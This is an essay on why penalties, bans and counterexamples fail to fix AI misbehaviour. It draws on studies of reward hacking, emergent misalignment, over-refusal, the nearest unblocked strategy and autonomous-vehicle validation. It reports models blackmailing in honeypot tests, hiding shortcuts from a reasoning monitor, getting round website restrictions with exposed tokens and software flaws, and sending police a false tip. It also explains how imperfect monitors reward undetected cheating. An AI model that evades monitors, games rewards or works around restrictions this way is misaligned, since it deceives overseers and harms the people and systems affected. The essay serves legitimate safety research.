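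In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. To discourage a behaviour, developers add a monitor, which may be another language model or a list of keywords, and subtract points whenever it flags an attempt. They do not have to write out the right behaviour, which helps when nobody knows the best solution. However, the penalty affects only behaviour that the model tries during training and the monitor flags. A single score for an attempt with hundreds of steps also does not show which step was at fault.

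Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish suppressing a capability from removing it, and cite evidence that refusal examples and preference data mainly suppress capabilities. The model can still have knowledge it has been trained not to use, and later training may bring the behaviour back, sometimes by accident. Unlearning methods, which aim to remove a capability, often leave traces of it too.

### Training on cases that resemble the test

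In 2025, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that models from several developers sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee is about to wipe the model and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time, according to an Anthropic post that skybrian quotes in *Teaching Claude why*.

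*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to fix this. Its main test averages results from three honeypots, which are scenarios that offer a model a tempting but unethical way to reach its goal. The model can blackmail someone in one, sabotage research in another and frame someone for a crime in the third. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time.

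The researchers first trained the model on scenarios similar to those in the test. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of them and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which a language model judged that the assistant had resisted the temptation to misbehave. This only lowered the rate of misbehaviour to 15%. Selecting transcripts with a reward model worked even worse, which the researchers attributed to the reward model being poor at recognising appropriate behaviour in such situations.

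Next they changed the answers in the transcripts by giving the assistant an extra instruction during generation, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents, act openly and leave final decisions to people. They deleted the instruction before training. The assistant still declined the bait in every transcript, but it now tended to discuss the ethics of the situation, whereas before it had often just ignored the bait. With the best instruction, the rate fell to about 3%.

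The most efficient training set, "difficult advice", contained no honeypots. In it, a user has an ethical dilemma and could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. Claude advises the user, then rewrites its answer to match Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The table compares the results (a token is a word or part of one).

| Added training data | Tokens | Bait taken |
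|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Honeypots, bait declined | 30 million | 15% |
| Honeypots, bait declined with ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Difficult advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The last two sets look equally good on this test but not on a separate automated audit, which covers a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on honeypots did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit, while the model trained on difficult advice did best overall. Anthropic saw a similar difference between its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorts to blackmail, but in situations very unlike the honeypots it misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on honeypots.

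Training on cases like the test has limited reach, and it therefore also makes the test a poor measure of behavior in other cases. According to Anthropic's post, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on blackmail. Haiku 4.5 also trained on the synthetic honeypots, so its score is weak evidence, and the scores of later models are stronger evidence.

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work better than only demonstrating the behaviour. Their evidence mostly supports this, but it does not isolate the reasons as the cause. They trained the model on advice about other people's dilemmas, which Claude rewrote in a final step. Without that step, the model misbehaved in 19% of the tests that tempted it to, barely less than with no added data. The rewriting may have improved several things at once, including the reasoning, the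 fit with the constitution and the overall quality of the advice.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried a less direct method. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools. They think that when the model had to act on its own in a dramatic plot, it fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about AIs that turn on people. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which supports this explanation. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, none of them written to address blackmail. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. These figures come from one scenario and a different training setup, so they cannot be ranked against those in the table.

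In tests on a smaller model, the benefit of the documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. More varied training data also helped. Honeypot scores improved faster when the researchers added tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats, even though the model never needed the tools. But the documents did not fully change how models describe themselves. The trained models, and even Opus 4.5, gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think.

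Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), Jack Lindsey, whose team studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also cites incidents where Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up disallowed actions. These incidents are stronger evidence than behaviour in a fictional dilemma, but they do not show how the same models would have behaved without the training. The advice experiment shows that a lesson can carry over to a very different situation, but Lindsey's experience suggests that developers cannot rely on this happening.

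### A penalty that hid the evidence

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning to look for misconduct, especially reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a sorting program might write one that prints the expected answers to the test cases without sorting anything.

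Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes a small training run in which a penalty for such shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any released model. Over its course, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

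These percentages measure different things. To put them on one scale, suppose the 26% rise applies to the shortcuts themselves and that the model initially took 100 of them.

| | Beginning | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentions | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it does not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

By this rough estimate, unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled, and mentioned ones fell by only a tenth. An engineer who counted hacking-related words would have seen a large improvement even though the problem got worse.

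In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. The penalty is therefore probably why the penalized model stopped mentioning them. It may not have caused the rise in shortcuts, since models can learn to take more of them whenever shortcuts are rewarded.

Training can produce this result without the model planning to hide anything, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60% of the time and earns 1 point when it does. A shortcut always earns 1 point, but the penalty for getting caught is 2 points. The monitor catches 90% of the shortcuts that the model mentions and 10% of those it does not.

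| Type of attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| Honest | 0.6 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 |

Training makes high-scoring attempts more likely, and unmentioned shortcuts score highest, so they become more common. Honest attempts would score best only if the monitor caught more than 20% of unmentioned shortcuts or the penalty rose above 4 points. A penalty that large would also make every false alarm more damaging.

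For a team that relies on counterexamples, this is worse than an ordinary failed repair. The team stops finding counterexamples, just as it would if the repair had worked. Shortcuts that the monitor misses also earn full reward, so they train the model to behave badly.

*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that any penalty based on an imperfect monitor can teach a model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, even if the monitor does not read the model's reasoning. The paper's alternative, GRAFT, lets the model learn from the shortcuts the monitor flags but confines what it learns from them to a separate set of parameters, which engineers remove after training. In the experiments, GRAFT could also prevent shortcuts the monitor could not detect, while the model still learned the intended task. This is probably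 because the removable parameters had learned something that detected and undetected shortcuts have in common. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors.

Google's policy of leaving written reasoning alone preserves useful evidence, but that evidence may be shrinking anyway. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

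### When a narrow lesson spreads

Training on honeypots had too narrow an effect, but researchers have also found that training on one kind of bad conduct can affect behaviour almost everywhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained models to write code with flaws that an attacker could use, and the models began to misbehave in conversations unrelated to programming. The original abstract from February 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), calls this emergent misalignment and reports that it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

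According to Nature Asia's Japanese press summary (2026), the original GPT-4o rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained version did so more than 80% of the time. On a set of unrelated questions, the retrained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. For instance, it might answer a philosophical question by saying that AI should enslave humanity, and it sometimes gave harmful or violent advice. The effect was broad but much weaker than the effect on code. The researchers chose these questions, so the 20% figure does not estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

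A referee notes in the peer review file for Betley's *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that this misalignment does not occur when the users in the training examples deliberately ask for insecure code. The code is insecure in both cases, and only the request differs. This makes sense if training selects among the rules that fit the examples. Examples in which nobody asked for flawed code fit both "write flawed code" and "harm the person you are working for", while those in which the user asked for it fit "do what the user asks", which the model already does.

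Kutasov and colleagues report a counterpart to this result. One of the instructions they tested, to stop at nothing to achieve a goal, makes misbehaviour more common. Training on well-behaved answers reduced later misbehaviour more when this instruction preceded them than when it was left out. Obedience cannot explain good answers that go against the instruction, so the model has to learn something else from them.

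Why would a model learn "harm the user" when "write flawed code" also fits the examples? Intelligibberish's *Why Teaching AI One Bad Trick Makes It Broadly Evil* (2026), a blog's summary of other people's research, reports that the general solution fits the training data better than the narrow one and is less sensitive to disturbance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule in one narrow training task, looking for a model that learned the task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example, though a search over schedules for a single task could easily miss one.

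Bad conduct also spreads unevenly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues used the model's activations on the test questions before the narrow training to partly predict which answers would become bad. The training shifted activations in similar directions for the training prompts and the test questions. Bad conduct thus seems to spread along connections the model already has, which would explain why a person looking only at the training examples could not foresee where it would spread.

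Those connections may be stronger for tasks that the model has learned well. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) used an artificial dataset with several tasks and five subject areas. For each task, the researchers measured how accurately a well-behaved model gave the intended answers, averaged over all five areas. They then trained the model on bad answers in one area and checked the others. Misconduct spread much further across areas when the model had learned the task well. This may be partly because a model is harder to corrupt on a task it has hardly learned.

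These results suggest why 10,000 examples of declined bait had so little effect and examples of insecure code had so much. Claude Sonnet 4 already declined the bait 78% of the time, and the researchers kept only transcripts in which the assistant declined. Most of these probably resembled what the model would have done anyway, so it had little to learn from them. GPT-4o hardly ever wrote insecure code, so the examples went against its usual behaviour, and one general change in the model could account for all of them. The rewritten advice also fits this pattern, because Claude's final answers differed from its first drafts and the drafts had little effect. This explanation is only a hypothesis, because it rests on a comparison across different models and tests. Sorting training examples by the probability the model assigns them would be an easy way to check it.

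If this is right, the number of counterexamples a team adds matters less than which rules they fit. A model may learn little more than "ignore the suspicious email" from ten thousand examples that all fit that rule. It can learn more from a much smaller set if the examples have nothing in common except the principle that the designers want it to learn.

### Refusing harmless requests

A model can also generalize too far toward caution. Someone who asks which cleaning products they should never mix wants to avoid making a poisonous gas, but the question shares most of its vocabulary with a request for instructions to make one. A model that has seen only refusals on this subject may learn to refuse both. Siddiqui and colleagues describe this over-refusal as a side effect of the generalization that makes refusal training useful, since developers expect refusals to extend to requests nobody listed.

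A language model's training data therefore needs control cases, like the scenes without a pedestrian that kept Luo and colleagues' driving model from braking at every parked vehicle. One could be the question about cleaning products, paired with a helpful answer. In preference training, a needless refusal of that question can be the rejected answer.

Even a low rate of wrongful refusals matters, because harmless requests are far more common than harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a model refuses 99% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones, then out of 100,000 requests it correctly refuses 99 and wrongly refuses 999. About 91% of its refusals are mistakes. Lowering the wrongful refusal rate to 0.1% would still leave about as many wrong refusals as right ones. A test that contains only forbidden requests does not measure wrongful refusals, so a model that refused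 everything would get a perfect score.

Control cases do not help when the harmless request and the harmful one are identical. A parent and a poisoner could both ask which cleaning products are dangerous together, and training cannot teach a model to tell them apart from the request alone. The developer has to choose one answer for both by weighing how many people of each kind are likely to ask and how much the answer would help them. In this example, the warning is printed on the bottle, so refusing to answer would protect almost nobody.

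Siddiqui and colleagues propose handling such cases separately from a small number of absolute limits. Detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal would be prohibited in any context, while ordinary alignment training would still cover judgements that depend on the user and the setting. They also conjecture that most of the performance lost in safety training comes from imposing limits, citing over-refusal in support. But over-refusal could equally result from training on refusal examples without enough harmless counterparts. Absolute limits also have borderline cases, since vaccine researchers need to know the biology that explains how a pathogen spreads.

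## Systems that search for what a prohibition leaves open

How much a gap in a prohibition matters depends on how the system reaches it. A chatbot reaches a borderline case when somebody happens to ask about one. A planning system scores many possible actions and takes the one with the highest score. Suppose the rules wrongly permit one harmful action among 1,000 available actions, and that action has the highest score. A system that chose at random would take it about once in 1,000 decisions, while the planning system would take it every time.

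The system's own search then leads straight to rare failures, as an attack on an image classifier does, even though nobody is trying to cause them. A gap's rarity is therefore little protection, even in ordinary use. The search can also happen during training, where reinforcement learning can make exploiting a gap a habit over thousands of attempts, even if the finished model never compares options.

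### The nearest unblocked strategy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described the problem in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital. His example is an AI whose goal is to make people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points for that, and it switches to cocaine. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it plans to invent a new one. After further penalties it tries building a separate machine to administer heroin, then paying people to do it, then running an advertising campaign. After one more penalty it goes back to taking out the rubbish, and the problem appears solved until the AI can alter brains directly so that they produce their own opiates.

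In general terms, the system in round i has a utility function Uᵢ, which gives every option a number, and it settles on the best option it can reach, Xᵢ. The designers reject Xᵢ and write a penalty meant to exclude it and everything like it. If Pᵢ(x) is the size of the penalty for option x, the new utility function is

Uᵢ₊₁(x) = Uᵢ(x) − Pᵢ(x)

The system's next choice looks acceptable, so the designers stop. Later, more options become available to it, and the one that scores highest under Uᵢ₊₁ is now Xᵢ₊₁, which lies just outside what the penalty covers. Xᵢ₊₁ tends to resemble Xᵢ because the penalty changed nothing else, so the features that gave Xᵢ its high score still give a high score to other options that have them.

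Yudkowsky grants that the sequence might not end in disaster if the AI kept checking new kinds of plan with its users, did not deceive them and let them edit its goals, but he would not want to rely on this. He worries more about the incentives, because each patch makes the current system look fine and a developer in a hurry has little reason to look further.

The argument has three preconditions. The system must be searching, so that when one way to a goal is closed, it may find another. The domain must be rich, with too many similar options for anyone to be sure of having described them all. And the system must lack an exact test of what its designers value.

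A single patch is enough in a domain as simple as tic-tac-toe. If a program must not play in the centre, its designers can check that none of the other eight squares has nearly the same strategic effect. Chess is far richer, but a chess program has an exact test of which final positions are wins, so nobody has to keep patching its standard of good play. Yudkowsky does imagine a weak early chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board. If its designers forbid that, it may well move the queen to the left edge instead. The program is then making the same blunder in a new place, although from outside it looks like a clever evasion of the rule.

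A broad enough penalty would end the sequence if the designers could define one. The single word "poisonous" makes a set of molecules seem simpler than it is, since the set's exact boundary is extremely complicated. According to Arbital, "low-value" is a word of the same kind, and a set of labelled examples is unlikely to specify everything it covers. A system that already had the complete concept would need only one instruction, to pursue the goal but not in low-value ways. The problem arises because the system lacks that concept, much as KataGo lacked a general idea of a ring of stones.

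Alignment researchers call a problem patch-resistant if they expect it to reappear elsewhere after a simple fix. The term is relative to current knowledge, because the problem may have a solution that nobody yet knows how to build, such as a better goal in place of another penalty.

### Counting the bans

Suppose the pavement robot now plans its own routes. It scores each route by how many minutes it saves compared with the main-road pavement. Its designers also care about danger and nuisance, which the score leaves out. The table gives their overall judgement of each route as its true value. A route with a true value below zero is unacceptable.

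| Route | Score (minutes saved) | True value | Banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| School playground | 20 | −8 | 1st |
| School sports field | 18 | −6 | 2nd |
| Cycle lane | 16 | −7 | 3rd |
| Bus lane | 14 | −9 | 4th |
| Crowded market hall | 12 | −3 | 5th |
| Canal towpath | 10 | 4 | – |
| Side-street pavement | 7 | 6 | – |
| Main-road pavement | 0 | 5 | – |

The robot starts in the playground. Each time the designers ban the route it is using, it moves to the next one down. After five bans it takes the towpath. That route is acceptable, so the designers stop, although the side street would have been better.

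The planning robot takes a bad route every time until the fifth ban, so the first four bans do not reduce the number of bad journeys. A robot that picked its route at random would take a bad one 62.5% of the time with no bans, then 57%, 50%, 40%, 25% and 0% of the time as the five bans were added. The third ban makes the planning robot's journeys worse, because it moves the robot from the cycle lane to the bus lane, the worst route of all.

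Penalties that are too small are even less effective. If the designers subtracted 5 minutes from a bad route's score instead of banning it, the robot would return to the playground after three penalties, because the playground would still score 15 and the bus lane 14.

An update then lets the robot use lifts and automatic doors, which opens four more routes.

| New route | Score (minutes saved) | True value | Banned |
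|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital corridor | 22 | −10 | 6th |
| Station concourse | 17 | −5 | 7th |
| Shopping centre | 13 | −2 | 8th |
| Covered footbridge | 11 | 5 | – |

With the five old bans still in force, the designers need three more before the robot settles on the footbridge. The robot behaved faultlessly just before the update, and no test on the old routes would have revealed the problem. The number of new bans needed depends on the good options as well as the bad ones. If the footbridge saved 15 minutes, two would be enough, because the shopping centre would never be the robot's top choice.

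In general, the designers need one ban for every unacceptable option that scores higher than the best-scoring acceptable one. More options do not necessarily mean more bans. If a route's score had nothing to do with its acceptability, the designers would need only 1.25 bans on average for five bad routes and three good ones, and fewer than 1.7 for a million routes in the same proportions. They need five for the original eight routes because the quickest ways across town run through places that people keep clear of traffic for good reason. So the argument is strongest where whatever makes an option harmful also raises its score, and much weaker where harm and score are unrelated.

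The designers could also lock the playground gate, which removes the route without changing how the robot is scored. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes between changing the reward and changing the environment for reward hacking generally. When an exploit comes from a flawed reward, designers usually change what the system earns points for. Other exploits arise because the designers left a constraint implicit in the environment, and the usual remedy is to enforce it there. The boundary is fuzzy, since the reward and the environment together define the task. Locking the gate also has the same weakness as a ban, because the robot will take the next gap in the fence if that is now the quickest way.

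### Replies from Christiano and Armstrong

Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky on the Arbital page. He accepts the reasoning but doubts that it applies to anything people will build. Maximising a goal while ruling out some bad solutions with an improvised penalty "looks totally doomed" to him, so he expects sensible developers to explore other designs. He argues that if developers can't define what they want, they have to build a system that does not maximise anything explicitly defined. He treats Yudkowsky's argument as a case against the whole design approach, and sees little point in studying how each patch to that approach would fail.

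Yudkowsky tried to trace the disagreement to different predictions about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich space of options. He expects that they will, including the "approval agents" that Christiano hoped would not. As a partial concession, he agreed to state on the page that the problem arises from maximising in rich domains where nobody can specify the right values precisely.

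Developers have since done much of what Christiano thought unlikely. They train language models on scores with penalties subtracted, and they revise the penalties when a model finds a way round them. But the finished model has habits that the score helped to form, rather than the score itself as an explicit goal, and these habits may be broader or narrower than the penalty. Deciding between the two views would require giving such a model new options after training and seeing whether it avoids everything resembling the penalised behaviour or only the penalised behaviour itself.

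Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, asks whether the patches could teach the system what it is missing. In his example, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, and its designers tell it not to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, then a red one, and the list of patches grows. Armstrong proposes that the robot infer from the list what the patches have in common, presumably that it should not break vases. He points out that even the rule about white vases requires some learning, because the robot has to recognise them in any place and any light. He accepts that a list of literal bans may never end, but argues that the system does not have to read it literally.

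Several rules usually fit the same list. On all five banned routes, the robot would get in people's way, and a robot that learned to avoid this would also stay out of the hospital corridor. But all five also save more than 10 minutes, while the three permitted routes do not. A robot that learned "never save more than 10 minutes" would avoid the hospital, the station and the shopping centre for the wrong reason, and would needlessly avoid the footbridge too. "Avoid routes that people complain about" also fits, and is worse, because a planner with that rule would favour bad routes that nobody watches. Armstrong raises a similar worry, that a system might learn to manipulate the people who issue the patches.

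A preference for simple rules helps with the vases, since "no vases" is simpler than a list of colours, but it does not help when the unwanted rule is simpler. For example, if a person rewards a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is simpler than any account of why the person presses it.

Armstrong's question is therefore empirical, and the answer may differ between systems. Engineers could show the route planner the first five bans, open the four new routes and see which of them it rejects without further instruction. The evidence so far is mixed. Training on advice about other people's dilemmas changed Claude's behavior in very different situations. But KataGo still lost to a larger ring after training on several versions of the ring attack.

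### Penalties on known exploits

A rule written against one trick can make another worth using. A well-known example is Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program, which designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required each fleet to keep part of its tonnage behind the lines as fuel tenders. Eurisko's designs used warships for this and swapped them with damaged ships from the front. For 1982 the organisers made the swap slower. By Lenat's account, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One loophole was to sink the fleet's own damaged ships so that they would not make the rest of it less agile. The program was supposed to win, so this search had no unwanted goal behind it.

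A controlled test would compare two training runs that differ only in whether they penalize one known exploit, and record whether another exploit replaces it. Google's run with the misapplied penalty came close to this test, but the unmentioned shortcuts that became more common in it were a concealed form of the old exploit rather than a new one.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a related experiment on counselling and creative writing. A reward model scored a language model's responses but not its reasoning. The reward model favoured certain patterns, and these spread to most of the responses and even to the reasoning. The researchers collected the bad behaviours and retrained the reward model on them, but the language model still learned to exploit it. The reward model's accuracy on its own test had barely changed, from 78.48%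 to 78.61%, so engineers could have learned almost nothing about the exploits from that test.

This is consistent with the nearest unblocked strategy problem, but also with an ordinary failure to learn. The retrained reward model may never have penalized the original patterns strongly enough, in which case the language model could have kept using them. The researchers had more success when they kept discovering and updating penalties during training, which allowed longer training and produced better responses. This method can penalize a pattern only after it has appeared in the language model's output.

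Penalties have worked well in other experiments. In *hacktrace* (2026), a language model learned to write programs under a prompt that allowed cheating. Without a penalty, 82–91% of its passing solutions were cheats. To penalize cheating, a monitor gave each attempt a cheating score ψ between 0 and 1, and the reward became R − λψ, where R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. With λ set to 2 or 10, only 1–5% of passing solutions were cheats. Smaller values of λ did not suppress cheating.

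The likely reason is in the formula. With λ = 2, a cheat earns less than an honest failure once its monitor score exceeds 0.5. If λ were 0.5, a cheat that the monitor was certain about would still earn half a point, which is more than an honest attempt that rarely passes would earn on average. A separate language model counted the cheats, so one that escaped the monitor could still appear in the results if that model recognised it.

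*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar success in a small test environment built to study reward hacking. The researchers subtracted a fixed amount, between 0.25 and 0.75, from the reward whenever they detected a hack. The model's true performance recovered and kept improving.

The contrast with the writing experiment fits Yudkowsky's preconditions. Tests for a program come close to an exact specification of what the designers want, and *Countdown-Code* could check during training whether an answer was really correct. Nobody has such a check for the quality of a counselling session. But the experiments used different models and methods, and the coding runs were short. The *hacktrace* run lasted 120 training steps on 200 problems, which may not have been enough for the model to find a subtler cheat.

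### Claude's workarounds

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action, from outside such experiments, in which Claude models affected real websites. According to Junghwan Park's Korean summary, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), most of them were what Anthropic calls persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish a task as instructed, it worked around the restriction instead of stopping. The table's right-hand column gives an innocent reading of each case.

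| Obstacle | What Claude did | Possible ordinary error |
|---|---|---|
| A university's public analysis tool returned an error | Used a flaw in the site's software to run its calculation there | Took the error for a fault to get past |
| A practice form would not open | Used the real form | Did not see that the difference mattered |
| Data required an access token or a fee | Used a token it found on the site | Took an exposed token for permission |
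| Its web tool limited the length of addresses | Used a free service that shortens them | Took the limit for a technical quirk |

In each case Claude chose an action that served the same purpose as the blocked one, as the idea of the nearest unblocked strategy would lead us to expect. Anthropic suggests that a model may learn this tendency when flaws in a training environment reward it for getting round restrictions, and then do the same elsewhere. But people get round error messages and length limits every day, and are often right to. The cases show that Claude sometimes fails to distinguish an obstacle from a prohibition, but not that it recognised a prohibition and looked for what it left open.

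These incidents are also weak evidence of how often this happens, because Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times and its staff searched the records for such cases. Anthropic rates their real-world impact as minimal and considers them much less serious than the security incidents it reported earlier in the year.

The best-known case fits the argument least well. Claude Haiku 4.5, tasked with inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the instructions. They banned purchases, logins, new accounts, the entry of personal details and any destructive submission, but they "did not rule out form submissions", which left the gap that Claude used. Yet no ban had closed off a better option,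 and the false tip earned Claude nothing more than a harmless example task would have, so Claude seems to have found the gap by chance rather than by searching for it.

The list may not have had a gap. Most people would call a false murder tip destructive, so a model that understood the last item as intended would not have needed a separate rule about forms. Such a rule might not have been enough anyway. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports a separate incident in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission.

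Research at OpenAI gives more weight to misunderstanding as an explanation. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models handled these worse in tests than in comparable real use, and the gap was widest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of the test's purpose. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose and telling it a false one both changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

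If Claude is similar, clearer instructions would prevent some of these incidents. Park reports that Anthropic agrees, but that it also relies on alignment training and classifiers because vague tasks come up every day in real use. To separate misunderstanding from search, researchers could run a comparable experiment in which they repeat the blocked tasks and explain to Claude what each restriction is for. If Claude had only misread the restriction, it should now respect it. If it still finds a way around, the explanation has not changed which action comes out best, and a longer list of bans is unlikely to change that either.

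## Estimating how many failures have not been found

Engineers who have patched every failure they know of still have to decide whether to release the system or keep looking. They can estimate how often unseen failures will occur, even though they can't count them. Self-driving cars are a good case because developers log the miles the cars drive and a single rare failure can kill someone.

### Miles without a failure

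Suppose that a car has a probability r of failing in any one mile, independently of all other miles. Its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)^n, which is very close to e^(−rn) when r is small. That chance falls to 5% when

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3/r

A car with a failure rate of r or higher therefore has at most a 5% chance of driving 3/r miles without failing. If a car drives that far without failing, its developers can claim with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below r. The bound on how many examples a learner needs uses the same argument.

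In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied this to deaths on American roads, which occurred at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. The result is about 275 million miles without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. The table also gives their results for more common events and for harder questions.

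| What the developer wants to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's rate is no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The car's rate is 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

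Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety". Fleets such as Waymo's have since grown large enough to make driving 275 million miles practical, but they are still far from reaching the figures in the billions.

The 95% describes the test rather than the car, and means that a car exactly as deadly as human drivers would pass only 5% of the time. A car half as deadly would pass only 22% of the time, because it would still cause 1.5 deaths on average over 275 million miles.

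If someone dies, the car fails the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers then have to start a new test and cannot extend the old one. They could have decided beforehand to allow one death, which would have required 435 million miles. But if they aim for no deaths in 275 million miles and switch to the longer test only after a death, the car gets a second chance to pass by luck. A car exactly as deadly as human drivers would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

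### After a software update

The calculation also assumes that the car and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini points out in a message quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. If the fleet of 100 cars received new software every month, each version would drive only about 1.8 million miles. Even with no deaths, we could conclude only that the version's death rate is below 164 per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate.

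Miles driven with earlier versions still provide some information about the new version if it behaves in nearly the same way. But engineers need evidence that it does, and retraining can change answers that were right before. Betschinske and colleagues warn that even small changes to a system can significantly affect its behaviour.

Developers can recover some of the lost evidence by replaying recordings of old drives through the new software. Betschinske and colleagues describe this as common practice and think it can replace new test drives when only the software has changed and the developers have validated the replay, but not when the sensors or their positions have changed. Recorded traffic also doesn't react to what the new software does, so a replay can miss failures like those of AutoVLA, which Luo and colleagues found only when they let the model's plans move the car.

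The repair loop conflicts with the zero-failure test because each time the team fixes a failure, it replaces the system it has evidence about with a new one.

### Failures seen only once

Engineers can use a log of failures to estimate the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind. If they have sorted 400 failures into kinds, and 60 of those kinds have occurred exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate of that chance is 60/400, or 15%. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, after developing it with Alan Turing at the British codebreaking centre Bletchley Park, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014).

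To see why it works, pick any failure in the log and imagine that it was the last one to happen. It would have been new at that point only if no other failure in the log is of the same kind, which is true of 60 of the 400. In symbols, let pᵢ be the probability that a failure is of kind i, and n the number of failures so far. The chance that the next failure is of a new kind is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^n

and the expected number of kinds seen once, divided by n, is

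Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1)

The two differ only by one in the exponent, which hardly matters when n is 400.

The estimate also shows how much patching can achieve. If the 400 failures occurred over 4 million miles, the car fails once every 10,000 miles, and kinds not yet seen cause about one failure every 67,000 miles. The car would still fail at roughly that second rate if engineers fixed every kind in the log perfectly, without creating new failures or fixing any unseen kinds by accident.

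Small logs give unreliable estimates, a problem that *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026) raises for a different use of the method. If a car has failed four times, twice in each of two ways, the estimate is zero, which is implausible after so few failures. The estimate also depends on how engineers define a kind of failure. Few kinds will have occurred only once if "missed a pedestrian" counts as one kind, but if every combination of clothing, weather and street counts separately, nearly all of them will have, and the estimate will be close to 100%. A useful definition would group failures that a single patch is likely to fix. The estimate also doesn't measure harm, so the unseen 15% could include the deadliest failures.

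*STADS* (2018) applies the method to fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs to find security flaws. It counts each path through the program's code as a kind, so it can give an estimate before anything has failed. After twelve hours of one run, the chance that the next input would follow a new path was about 7 in a million. *STADS* uses this figure as an upper limit on the chance that the next input will reveal a vulnerability. The limit applies to inputs from that tool, and an attacker may choose quite different ones.

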